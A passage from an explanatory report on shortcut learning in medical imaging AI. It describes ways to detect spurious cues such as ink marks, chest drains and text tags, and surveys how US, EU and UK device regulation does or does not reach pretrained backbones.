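Text pretraining is a plausible source of this habit. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) cites research going back to 2016 on models that answered questions about ordinary photographs from language patterns. But models can also learn such patterns later, from training on pairs of medical questions and answers. If the answer to most fracture questions in that training set were yes, a model could learn to say yes from that data alone. To separate the two sources, researchers would need to give the same medical training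 to models with different text pretraining, and then test them with swapped images. In the medical training data, yes and no would have to be equally common for each type of question.

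## How can a shortcut be detected before a model is used on patients?

The most reliable way to detect a suspected shortcut is to add the artefact to an image, or remove it, and see whether the model's output changes. A hospital can do this without access to the model's weights. Testing on images from other hospitals also helps, but it misses shortcuts that the hospitals share. No current method reliably finds shortcuts that nobody suspects. Determining whether a shortcut came from the pretrained network or the clinical data usually requires retraining the model.

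### Adding or removing the artefact

Testers take images without the artefact, make a copy of each with the artefact added, and run the model on both. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn the result into a "spurious score":

spurious score = P(the model predicts class j with the artefact, given that it did not predict j without it)

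Here j is the class that went with the artefact in training.

Suppose a hospital tests a pneumonia model on 200 X-rays of healthy patients. The model gives 20 false positives. The testers then add the same text tag to the corner of every image, and the number rises to 60. Sorting the images by both results might give this:

| | Positive with tag | Negative with tag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive without tag | 18 | 2 | 20 |
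| Negative without tag | 42 | 138 | 180 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The spurious score is 42 out of 180, or 23%. The totals alone would show a net rise of 40 false positives, which could mean that anywhere from 40 to 60 images became false positives. If the tag had no consistent effect, the 44 images whose result changed should have split about evenly between the two directions, and the chance of a split as uneven as 42 to 2 would be less than one in a billion.

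As in the ink study, pairing rules out differences between patients as an explanation. If the hospital had instead compared 200 healthy patients whose X-rays already had tags with 200 whose X-rays did not, it could have found the same 60 and 20 false positives because the two groups differed. For example, staff might add tags mainly to bedside X-rays, and patients X-rayed at the bedside might have old scars or fluid that resemble pneumonia.

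Any patch might disturb the model by covering part of the image, so testers should repeat the experiment with a blank patch of the same size. If the blank patch produced 25 false positives, covering the corner would account for about 5 of the 40 extra false positives seen with the tag. Testers also need images of diseased patients to learn whether the tag raises all scores equally or changes their order.

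The numbers also don't show where the shortcut came from. The same 42 changes could occur because the backbone learned the response from photographs, because tags predicted pneumonia in the clinical data, or for both reasons.

Some artefacts are hard to add or remove convincingly. Generative image-editing software can help. *Mask of Truth* cites one example that restricts changes to an automatically chosen area and another that lets the user specify which areas to change and which to keep. Testers still have to check that the edit did not alter signs of disease.

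### Comparing patients with and without the artefact

A chest drain pasted into an image may not look like a real one, so testers often compare real patients with and without drains. This requires a drain label for every image, which most collections lack. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector that can supply these labels. Its developers set a low cut-off so that it would miss few drains. On held-out images, it found every drain and labelled 97.1% of the images correctly.

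Those figures probably overstate how well the detector works on other patients. Its training and test images came from NEATX, a set of drain annotations for ChestX-ray14. According to Pedersen and colleagues, NEATX covers only patients with a pneumothorax, so the 97.1% doesn't measure accuracy in healthy patients. The faulty drain labels they had found in healthy patients came from another detector trained on NEATX.

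Shortcuts are also hard to detect when the groups being compared are small. In a second test, Pedersen and colleagues compared pneumothorax detection on images from two brands of scanner. The AUC was 0.852 for one brand, which had only four pneumothorax cases in the test set, and 0.801 for the other. With so few cases, this gap is no evidence of a shortcut, and a small gap would not have ruled one out.

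Testers should compare the groups' false-positive rates as well as their AUCs, because the AUC can change little even when false alarms rise, as in the ink study. But the groups may differ in other ways, so a gap between them is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a change between paired images.

### Covering the organ

Unlike adding an artefact or comparing groups, covering the organ doesn't require testers to suspect a particular cue. If a model can still detect lung disease when the lungs are hidden, it must be using something else in the image.

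*Mask of Truth* reports a test for shortcuts on PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays. The team trained a DenseNet-121 on complete images to recognise five conditions, then tested it on images with the lungs removed and on images showing only the lungs. For every condition, the model did better on the images without lungs. For some conditions, its AUC on the lungs alone was close to or below 0.5.

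The image outside the lungs could still have contained medically relevant information, since fluid or an enlarged heart may be visible there. To check, the team showed a radiology resident images with the lungs covered. The resident found only 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of them an enlarged heart. Medical evidence is therefore unlikely to explain the model's performance, although a network might detect real signs that a person would miss.

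The team also trained new models on images without lungs. These models had an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray view. Training new models this way shows which cues the dataset contains, but not which of them the original model uses. To find that out, testers have to cover the organ in images they give to the finished model.

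Covering the organ in an image can help detect shortcuts elsewhere in the image, but not inside the organ. In photographs of the eye, doctors look for signs of glaucoma in the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Models trained and tested with the disc covered had AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44, depending on the shape of the cover, so they had learned little from the rest of the image.

The team then tested whether models used the size of the disc, which is not in itself a sign of glaucoma. They enlarged the visible area around the disc in one class of images at a time. For a model trained on isolated discs, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0. But cutting out the discs makes their size unusually easy to detect, so a model trained on complete photographs might rely on size much less.

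A covered image also looks unlike anything in the training data, and the model may react to the cover itself. Vision transformers offer a way around this, because they can process an image with some of its patches missing. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, delete one of an image's 196 patches at a time and record how much the model's confidence falls. They then calculate

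M-TSI = (largest fall from a patch outside the object) / (largest fall from a patch inside it)

If deleting a corner label lowers the model's confidence by 0.30 and the largest drop from deleting a patch inside the object is 0.10, the score is 3. A score above 1 suggests that the model depends more on the surroundings than on the object.

Kang and colleagues found mammograms in which the influential patches lay outside the breast. These are individual examples, so they do not show how common the problem is. The method could also miss a cue that appears in several patches, because deleting one copy leaves the others in place.

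### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

A model can encode a patient's age without using it for the diagnosis. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called ShorT for testing whether a model uses age. The researchers train many versions of the model that encode age to different degrees. If the versions with less age information are consistently fairer, the model was probably using age as a shortcut.

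Each version has one output for the disease and another for age, both connected to the same backbone. During training, the team multiplies the updates from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the backbone encode age more strongly, and a negative one removes information about age. Brown and colleagues trained five models with each of 25 factors, for a total of 125.

They then froze each backbone and trained a new final layer to predict age. A larger average error meant that the backbone contained less age information. They measured unfairness by how quickly the disease model's error rates changed with age. A value of s on their scale corresponds to a difference of about e^(10s) − 1 per decade, so 0.01 means about 10.5%.

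The table gives the results for models that detect fluid around the lungs. A negative correlation means that models with less age information were fairer.

| Training data | Correlation between age error and unfairness | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.22 | Yes |
| Biased, with an average age gap of 11.2 years between patients with and without fluid | −0.67 | Yes |
| Balanced by age | 0.12 | No |

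These results also show that measuring how well a model encodes age is not enough to detect a shortcut, because a model can encode age without relying on it heavily. Among models that could predict age to within about nine years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life after balanced training and 47% after biased training, even though the age information was about equally accurate in both groups.

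Unequal performance does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. In a study of a model for skin conditions, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. Performance varied by up to 53% per decade, but changing the amount of age information had no significant effect on fairness. The p-value was 0.07, so a weak shortcut remains possible, but other causes probably explain most of the difference. For example, acne may look different in older patients.

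ShorT requires the training data and dozens of new models, so it tests a training procedure rather than a finished product. It can also give misleading results if the factors barely change the encoding or some age groups are small. Brown and colleagues tested age and race, but a developer could replace the age output with one for chest drains.

### Testing a dataset for contrast and sharpness

Differences in contrast and sharpness are harder to isolate than a tag, because signs of disease also consist of contrast and detail. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) look for these differences in the dataset, using networks they call detectives.

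The researchers randomly split 46,894 chest X-rays that showed no disease into two halves. They changed the sharpness of one half and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since none of the X-rays showed disease, the network could succeed only by detecting sharpness. They trained a second network to detect contrast in the same way.

Each detective then had to pass two checks on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital system. In the first, the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and period, so the detective should not have been able to separate them, and its AUC was close to 0.5. In the second, the team altered one class, and the detective separated the classes perfectly.

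On COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, the sharpness detective had an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detective had an AUC of 0.81. A model could therefore do fairly well on COVIDx without recognising the disease. A diagnostic model that Zhang and colleagues trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on familiar data, but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside datasets. A model trained on the Henry Ford images had an AUC of 0.78 on familiar data and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same outside datasets. Sharpness and contrast may not explain the whole drop for the COVIDx model, because COVIDx may contain other shortcuts.

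A dataset can pass this test and still contain shortcuts. Images from the Valencia region of Spain gave AUCs of 0.47 for sharpness and 0.56 for contrast, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Yet the COVID-19 model that Ben Ahmed and colleagues trained on images from that region did much worse on images from elsewhere.

Examining the data can reveal a cue but not whether a finished model uses it. If the cue is image sharpness, testers can check by changing the sharpness of their own images and comparing the model's scores before and after.

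### Can heatmaps reveal an unknown shortcut?

Heatmaps can help testers confirm a visible shortcut they already suspect, but they are unreliable for finding an unsuspected one. Adebayo and colleagues tested this with models that estimate bone development from hand X-rays. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to every image of a child who had not reached puberty. They compared models that clearly relied on the added artefact (spurious score above 0.85) with models that scored below 0.1.

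On images with a tag, heatmaps from models that relied on the tag highlighted it. The team scored how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that showed only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. Across four heatmap methods, models that relied on the tag averaged 0.65 to 0.81. Models that did not rely on it still averaged 0.46 to 0.61, so a tester could easily raise a false alarm. With the blurred background, the heatmaps were unreliable even when the team knew what to look for.

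Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The median rating for a classifier with a shortcut was 4 without an explanation and 3 with a heatmap. The heatmap may have made people more cautious, but it did not lead them to reject the model. Even participants who knew about possible shortcuts gave it a median of 3.

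Only one group clearly rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2. Its members knew about the possible shortcuts and saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance. Radiologists might do better with medical images, but they would still need to know which concept to test.

Heatmaps are hard to interpret partly because testers, such as a hospital assessing a product, usually have no shortcut-free version of the model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view of detecting unknown shortcuts this way, but its evaluation compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut.

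Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, present OSCAR, a method that tests for shortcuts by comparing models. To check whether a model uses a patient's sex, they train a second model on data balanced by sex and a third to predict sex. They divide each image into regions and rank the regions by their importance to each model. The first model may be using sex as a shortcut if its ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced model's ranking does.

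OSCAR does not require people to see the cue, which is useful because doctors generally cannot identify what a network uses to predict sex from a brain scan. Achara and colleagues found that OSCAR's results followed the strength of the false link in the training data, including in chest X-rays and brain MRI. However, OSCAR needs data labelled with the suspected attribute, and two models could use the same region for different reasons.

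An ordinary heatmap can still suggest what to test next. In *Mask of Truth*, heatmaps for an enlarged heart highlighted pacemakers as well as the heart. A tester could then remove the pacemakers from the images and check whether the scores fall.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Testers can train the probes described earlier to predict an artefact or patient attribute, rather than disease, from a model's features. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software package that combines probes with other statistical tests. The team ran 13 tests on the features that seven backbones produced from CheXpert chest X-rays. For each backbone, six to eight of the tests detected the patient's sex.

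Those counts overstate the evidence because three of the 13 tests always raised an alarm, even on random data with no link to any attribute. Of the other ten, between three and five detected sex. Cajas and colleagues recommend using these adjusted counts. In experiments on artificial data, requiring at least seven of 12 tests to agree eliminated the false alarms.

The probes detected sex but not race, although several other tests flagged race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the features encode race in a way too complicated for a simple probe to detect. That is possible, but the evidence that the features encode race is weak because, of the five tests that flagged attributes most often, three always give false alarms on random data and a fourth does so when the list of features is long. Even if the features do encode race, that would not prove that the model relies on it.

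Probes look only for attributes that the tester has labelled. A sparse autoencoder can suggest cues without such labels. It converts a model's features into a much longer list in which only a few entries are active for any image, so each entry is more likely to correspond to one recognisable thing, such as a tube or a rib. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), ten such entries were enough to recover 87.8% of the original features' performance on later tasks, and a person could inspect that many.

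Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, searched for shortcuts in RAD-DINO, a backbone trained on chest X-rays. They froze the backbone and trained a pneumothorax classifier on its outputs, using 1,152 images in which every patient with the disease had a drain and no other patient did. From the 12,288 features of a sparse autoencoder, they kept the 120 that best separated the two classes. They then asked a language model to judge whether each feature represented evidence of the disease or something else.

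The language model had no drain labels, and in one version of the experiment it was told only to look for cues that were not evidence of pneumothorax. It flagged entries for drains, wires from heart monitors, printed text and image borders. To test whether these entries mattered, Fel and colleagues retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on them. In the worst of the four combinations of disease and drain, accuracy was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on balanced data. With the penalty, accuracy was at least 56.0% in several versions of the experiment.

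This is among the most promising evidence that testers can find shortcuts they have not named, and the retraining shows that at least some of the flagged entries affected the diagnosis. But each combination had only 25 test patients, so one patient changed its accuracy by four percentage points. The team also used drain labels to choose the training settings. Drains matched the disease perfectly, so entries for drains were bound to be among the 120 that best separated the classes. Entries for a weaker shortcut might not have ranked that high.

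Layer-by-layer probes and attention-head analysis, both described earlier, can also suggest where to look for shortcuts. Testers should confirm a suspected shortcut by editing images and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

### Tracing a shortcut to its source

Once a paired test has found a shortcut, developers can repeat it on the backbone as it was before any clinical training. A backbone produces features instead of a diagnosis, so they measure how much the tag changes those features. They should compare this with the effect of a blank patch, since almost any edit changes the features slightly.

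For a model with a frozen backbone, the link between the features and the diagnosis is exact:

change in score = w · [φ(image with tag) − φ(image without tag)]

Suppose the tag raises one feature from the backbone φ by 2 and changes no others, and the final layer's weights w give that feature a weight of 0.8. The score, which σ converts to a probability, rises by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. That would raise a healthy patient's probability from 0.27 to 0.65. The response of 2 comes from pretraining and the weight of 0.8 from clinical training.

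If the pretrained backbone does not respond to the tag before clinical training, a model that keeps the backbone frozen cannot react to the tag. If the backbone does respond, the feature's weight could be 0.8 because tags predicted pneumonia in the clinical data, or because the same feature also responds to real signs of pneumonia. With full fine-tuning, developers can compare the backbone's response before and after clinical training. A response that appears only afterwards suggests that the model learned it from the clinical data.

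To go further, developers have to rebuild the model. The next table continues the example of the 200 healthy X-rays, assuming that every model's cut-off gives 20 false positives without tags. It shows how many false positives there would be with tags if the shortcut came through each route alone.

| Model tested | Locally learned shortcut | Inherited sensitivity | Inherited reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
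| Original | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Same clinical data, different backbone without a response to tags | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Same clinical data, random starting weights | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Original backbone, all tags removed from the clinical data | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Real models will often give intermediate numbers because more than one route can contribute. Developers should also train each version several times, since chance can change how much a model relies on a cue. The versions need similar accuracy on untagged images, a condition that the randomly started networks in the lung mass experiments did not meet.

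Ideally, a different backbone has the same architecture, so that only the pretraining changes. Kang and colleagues compared three transformers with the same architecture, all pretrained on ImageNet. On photographs that all three classified correctly, the average M-TSI was 0.64 for the model trained on category labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. DINO and MAE were pretrained by self-supervision. The pretraining method can therefore affect how much a model depends on an object's surroundings, even when the architecture and photographs are the same.

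Developers can also test for inherited reliance with a known cue from the source data that never appears in the clinical data. Kang and colleagues found that watermarks strongly influenced some predictions on ImageNet photographs, and earlier work had linked Chinese watermarks to particular ImageNet categories. If a hospital's X-rays contain no such watermarks, clinical training could not have rewarded the model for using the watermarks themselves, so developers can add one to test images and measure the change in the scores.

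The model might still react because the watermark is bright or unfamiliar, so the test needs two controls. A blank patch with similar contrast shows whether any bright mark has the same effect. A model trained from random weights on the same X-rays shows whether the reaction occurs without pretraining. If the pretrained model reacts much more than the one trained from scratch, and the blank patch doesn't explain the difference, the reaction probably came from pretraining. This would be strong evidence about watermarks, but it would not show that the model's reaction to drains also came from pretraining.

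### What a hospital can test without the weights

A hospital that can submit its own images to a product and see the results can run the most useful tests itself. Numerical scores are better than yes-or-no answers because they show changes that do not cross the cut-off.

| Test | Possible without the weights? | What else the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing an artefact | Yes | Edited copies of its own images |
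| Comparing patients with and without an artefact | Yes | Confirmed diagnoses and artefact labels |
| Covering the organ | Yes | Outlines of the organ |
| Contrast and sharpness detectives | Yes, on its own data | Detectives that have passed both checks |
| Heatmaps | Sometimes | A built-in display, or many repeated runs |
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | Only if the vendor supplies the model's features | Labels for probes; many images for an autoencoder |
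| ShorT | No | The training data and the ability to retrain |
| Testing the untouched backbone | Only if the vendor names it and it is publicly available | Paired images |
| Rebuilding from another backbone | No | The training data and full training procedure |
| Adding a cue known from the source data | Yes, but without the control model | Knowledge of the source and clinical data |

Some heatmap methods need only the model's outputs. SHAP, used in *Mask of Truth*, hides different parts of an image and records how the prediction changes. The paper allowed 1,000 model runs per image, which may be impractical with a commercial product.

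The paired test is enough to show the hospital in the example that tags cause false alarms and that it should not rely on the product for tagged images. The hospital would need the developer's help to find out whether a new backbone or cleaner clinical data would fix the problem.

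## What do regulators require to be validated, and does it reach the backbone?

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom require manufacturers to validate the finished device, but none requires a separate test of the pretrained network inside it. The FDA recommends that manufacturers name the pretraining data, but that guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The EU's AI Act will require some documentation of pretrained components in medical devices, but not before August 2028.

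### How US clearance works

Most AI imaging products reach the US market through a 510(k) application, in which the manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the evidence must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate can be a device without AI, according to the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Products with no suitable predicate need a different and usually longer review.

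Because the comparison is between whole devices, a manufacturer can establish equivalence without separate evidence about the backbone. A shortcut can also pass from one product to the next. If a new device and its predicate both overreact to surgical ink, and both companies test mostly on unmarked moles, the new device will look as good as the predicate.

Some binding US rules mention confounders. The FDA sets "special controls" for many types of device, which manufacturers must meet to sell them. For several kinds of radiology software, including triage tools, these controls require test data with enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each, and subgroups can be defined by "clinically relevant confounders". A chest drain in a pneumothorax test would seem to qualify, but the rules do not list specific artefacts, so much depends on what the manufacturer proposes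 and what the FDA's reviewers think to ask.

### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

Guidance has less force than these rules. The FDA uses "should" in guidance documents to recommend an approach, and a manufacturer can choose another that satisfies the law.

The January 2025 draft shows that the FDA knows about shortcuts. Its examples include melanoma photographs that contain a ruler and a dataset in which the same instrument took every image of a diseased patient. The FDA also warns that a false correlation is particularly hard to find when the same confounder is in both the development and validation data. The letter-reading model in the first section passed its test because its development and test data shared a confounder.

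The main safeguard is independent test data. In draft guidance, the FDA recommends that test images generally come from clinical sites that supplied none of the development data, and that developers have no access to those images. It considers a single site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The main test set for Chest-CAD, which the FDA cleared before it wrote the draft, would not have met the recommendation for separate sites because it shared sites with the training data.

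Testing at new sites does little to expose cues that hospitals share, such as ink and chest drains. Subgroup results could expose some of them. The FDA recommends reporting performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and imaging equipment, along with "other relevant confounding factors". Ink and drains would have to come under that last phrase. The FDA asks for reasonable numbers in the subgroups, but they have to be large enough for a statistically reliable result only if the company makes a specific claim about them. The scanner comparison described in the previous section had only four pneumothorax cases, too few to reveal much.

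Two less prominent recommendations may matter more. The first is that manufacturers should process test images only in ways that match real use, so a company could not crop the ink out of its test images unless the product also did so in the clinic. The second is that manufacturers should assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data", where the risk justifies it. Adding ink to photographs of unmarked moles would be a good way to do this, but manufacturers choose which changes to test.

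For products that assist doctors, the main evidence usually comes from a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software. A doctor who sees the ink may dismiss the false alarm it triggers, so the software can do well in such a study despite its shortcut. That is a fair result if doctors also dismiss such alarms in practice, but they may have less time to check them in a busy clinic.

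The draft covers pretraining only briefly. Manufacturers should explain any pretrained model they used, including how they obtained it and what dataset it was pretrained on. They should also describe the model in enough detail for a competent specialist to build an equivalent one. A reviewer would then know if a product started from ImageNet, and might ask about lettering or fine texture. However, these are requests for documentation, not for tests of the backbone. The information would go into the software section of the application, so the public might never see it.

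The FDA has been slow to finish this guidance. For fiscal 2026, it put the final version on its B-list, the documents it intends to publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved it to the top tier on 1 October 2026 and aimed to finalise it over the following 12 months. Until the guidance is final, even the recommendation to name the pretraining data is only a proposal.

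### Changes after clearance

A manufacturer that discovers a shortcut may want to retrain the model or replace the backbone. Under US regulations, a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new 510(k), unless the FDA has already accepted the change as part of a predetermined change control plan. In that plan, the company describes the modifications it intends to make and how it will test them.

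The FDA set out its final policy on these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a plan lets a manufacturer update its AI software without a new application for each covered change, and that the guidance specifies when a modification still needs one.

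Such a plan could make it easier to remove a shortcut. A company might get permission in advance to retrain on images with balanced numbers of inked moles and melanomas, provided the new version passes a paired ink test. But if the company checks each new version only on the same unmarked images, an update could strengthen the model's response to ink and still pass.

### The 2026 paper on generative AI

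In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other content. The paper is the agency's most direct treatment of products built on another company's foundation model, but it sets no policy. According to the FDA's accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses.

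The paper would not cover a conventional mole classifier, even one built on a large pretrained network, because such a model outputs a score rather than new content. The paper's reasoning about components could still influence how the FDA treats such classifiers.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of the FDA paper, explains that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, whoever made the foundation model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA paper as specifying evaluation of the device as configured for real use, "not the foundation model standing alone".

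The proposed evaluation has two stages. Manufacturers would first run large numbers of automated or laboratory tests in up to ten areas, including safety, clinical knowledge and reliability. They would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, which could mean anything from a review of past patient data to a prospective trial. According to Innolitics's summary, the reliability tests cover repeated runs, rephrased questions, the order of inputs and long conversations. None of these reliability tests would show whether a model had answered a question about an X-ray without using the X-ray. Swapping the image, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, would be a useful addition.

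The FDA's paper also discusses the risk that manufacturers may know little about the third-party foundation models they build on, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. The FDA suggests a "device master file", through which a foundation model's developer could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about the model. Device manufacturers could then refer to that information in their applications with the developer's permission.

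According to Innolitics, the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different patient groups and any commitment to announce updates. This is much more information about a pretrained model than the January 2025 draft requests. Filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the device manufacturer would still have to show safety and effectiveness independently.

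Confidentiality might persuade developers to take part, but it also limits who learns what the file contains. Under the FDA's existing master file system, a supplier can show trade secrets to the agency without showing them to its customer. An FDA reviewer might therefore learn that text in the corner of an image affects a foundation model's output, while the device manufacturer and the hospital do not. The FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

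The supplier can also update the model after the device manufacturer has tested it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from recording the change in the manufacturer's own quality system to getting FDA authorisation before it takes effect. Predetermined change control plans are one possible way to handle updates. An update could introduce an inherited shortcut into a product that had none when the FDA cleared it, so it would be sensible to repeat the artefact tests after each one.

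The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this, arguing that monitoring catches failures that no earlier study could predict. This is probably true of failures that reduce accuracy, but a shortcut may not reduce it.

### Responses to the paper

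Comments closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500, and their advice varied widely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and foundation model developers, wants tests of the specific tasks a device will perform. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to judging a model's general "competency" and recommends finding out where a system performs reliably and where it does not. A paired artefact test would suit that approach well, although the Chamber does not propose one.

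Groups representing doctors and hospitals are more concerned with who is responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these products, because they say the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is strong for shortcuts, because a hospital needs the developer's help to trace their cause.

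The FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027 include draft guidance on generative AI, according to Taylor. As of 3 November, the agency was still planning to develop the policy, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

### European device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is binding and already applies. Software that provides information for diagnosis usually needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether a product meets the rules. The manufacturer must identify known and foreseeable hazards, reduce the risks and support its claims with a clinical evaluation. The software must perform reliably and repeatably for its intended use.

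The technical file must include evidence that the manufacturer has validated the software "as used in the finished device". The manufacturer must also describe how it designed and developed the software, and that description may mention a pretrained backbone. But the regulation dates from 2017 and has no specific provision on pretraining, so a notified body can approve a product without evidence about the backbone itself.

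The duty to consider known hazards could still work against documented shortcuts. Winkler and colleagues published their ink study in 2019, so a company now selling skin cancer software would struggle to argue that ink is unforeseeable. A shortcut that nobody has described is much less likely to appear in a hazard analysis.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act adds a second set of binding duties. It classes an AI medical device as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's approval. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027 (DLA Piper, *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*), but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed them by a year. IntuitionLabs' *EU Digital Omnibus* gives the new date as 2 August 2028, which is fixed even if the technical standards aren't ready. Missing standards were a key reason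 for proposing a delay, according to Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025).

The amendments left medical devices in the high-risk category, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* reports that machinery, by contrast, received a full exemption from direct application of the Act. Medical device manufacturers will have to meet both the Act and device law, but they can do so through a single assessment under device law.

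Four parts of the Act bear on shortcuts:

- **Data governance (Article 10).** Manufacturers must document where their data came from, examine it for biases likely to affect health and safety, and take steps to reduce them. The data must be relevant to the intended purpose and sufficiently representative.
- **Robustness (Article 15).** A system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in its surroundings. Pretrained components appear here only in connection with cybersecurity, as something an attacker might tamper with.
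- **Technical documentation (Annex IV).** Manufacturers must describe any use of pretrained systems from third parties, including how they integrated or modified them.
- **Suppliers (Article 25).** A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the manufacturer the information and technical access it needs to comply. This does not apply to suppliers that release components publicly under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

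The documentation duty clearly applies to the backbone, but it is less clear that the data duty does. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and pretraining fits those parameters too. Read literally, Article 10 could therefore require a manufacturer of software that assesses moles to examine more than a million ImageNet photographs for bias. Few companies could do this meaningfully, and it is hard to see how photographs of objects and animals could be made representative of skin patients. A narrower reading, limited to the clinical data, would be easier to apply but would exclude the pretraining data, which is the source of any inherited reliance on shortcuts.

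The exception for open-source suppliers is important because many developers download public weights. These developers would still have to document the backbone, but the organisation that released it would not have to help them. The Act also requires makers of general-purpose AI models to provide documentation, but an ordinary ImageNet classifier is too narrow to count as one.

These duties may not apply directly to medical devices even after the 2028 date. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, describes a separate European Commission proposal to move the device regulations to another section of the Act's annex, so that the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to medical devices directly. If the EU adopts that proposal, the clearest legal duty to document a pretrained component could end before any device manufacturer has had to meet it.

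### The UK and international principles

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are binding. They are based on older EU directives and, like the current EU regulation, focus on the safety and performance of the finished device. They do not specifically require testing or documentation of a pretrained backbone. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces them, is working on rules better suited to newer AI. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American regulators discussed these efforts at a conference in Boston in October 2026.

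The two agencies and Health Canada had already published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. An international forum of device regulators adopted a revised version in 2025. The principles, which are voluntary, call for training and test data to be independent, including in how and where hospitals acquired the images. They also call for testing under clinically relevant conditions and accounting for possible confounders. The FDA draws on them in its draft guidance, particularly the principle that developers should test how people and AI perform together. None of the ten calls for a separate test of a pretrained network.

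### One product with an ink shortcut

Suppose a company wants to sell a new skin cancer classifier. Years ago, one of its engineers downloaded a public backbone for it and didn't record which one. The classifier wrongly flags 15.9% of unmarked benign moles and 54.2% of inked ones, the rates Winkler and colleagues measured in Moleanalyzer pro.

The company tests it on 100 benign moles from each of three new hospitals. Two photograph moles before marking them. The third inked 30 of its 100 moles before photographing them.

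| Test images | Benign moles | Expected false alarms | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 100 | 16 | 84% |
| Second hospital | 100 | 16 | 84% |
| Third hospital | 100 | 27 | 73% |
| All three | 300 | 59 | 80% |
| All unmarked moles | 270 | 43 | 84% |
| All inked moles | 30 | 16 | 46% |

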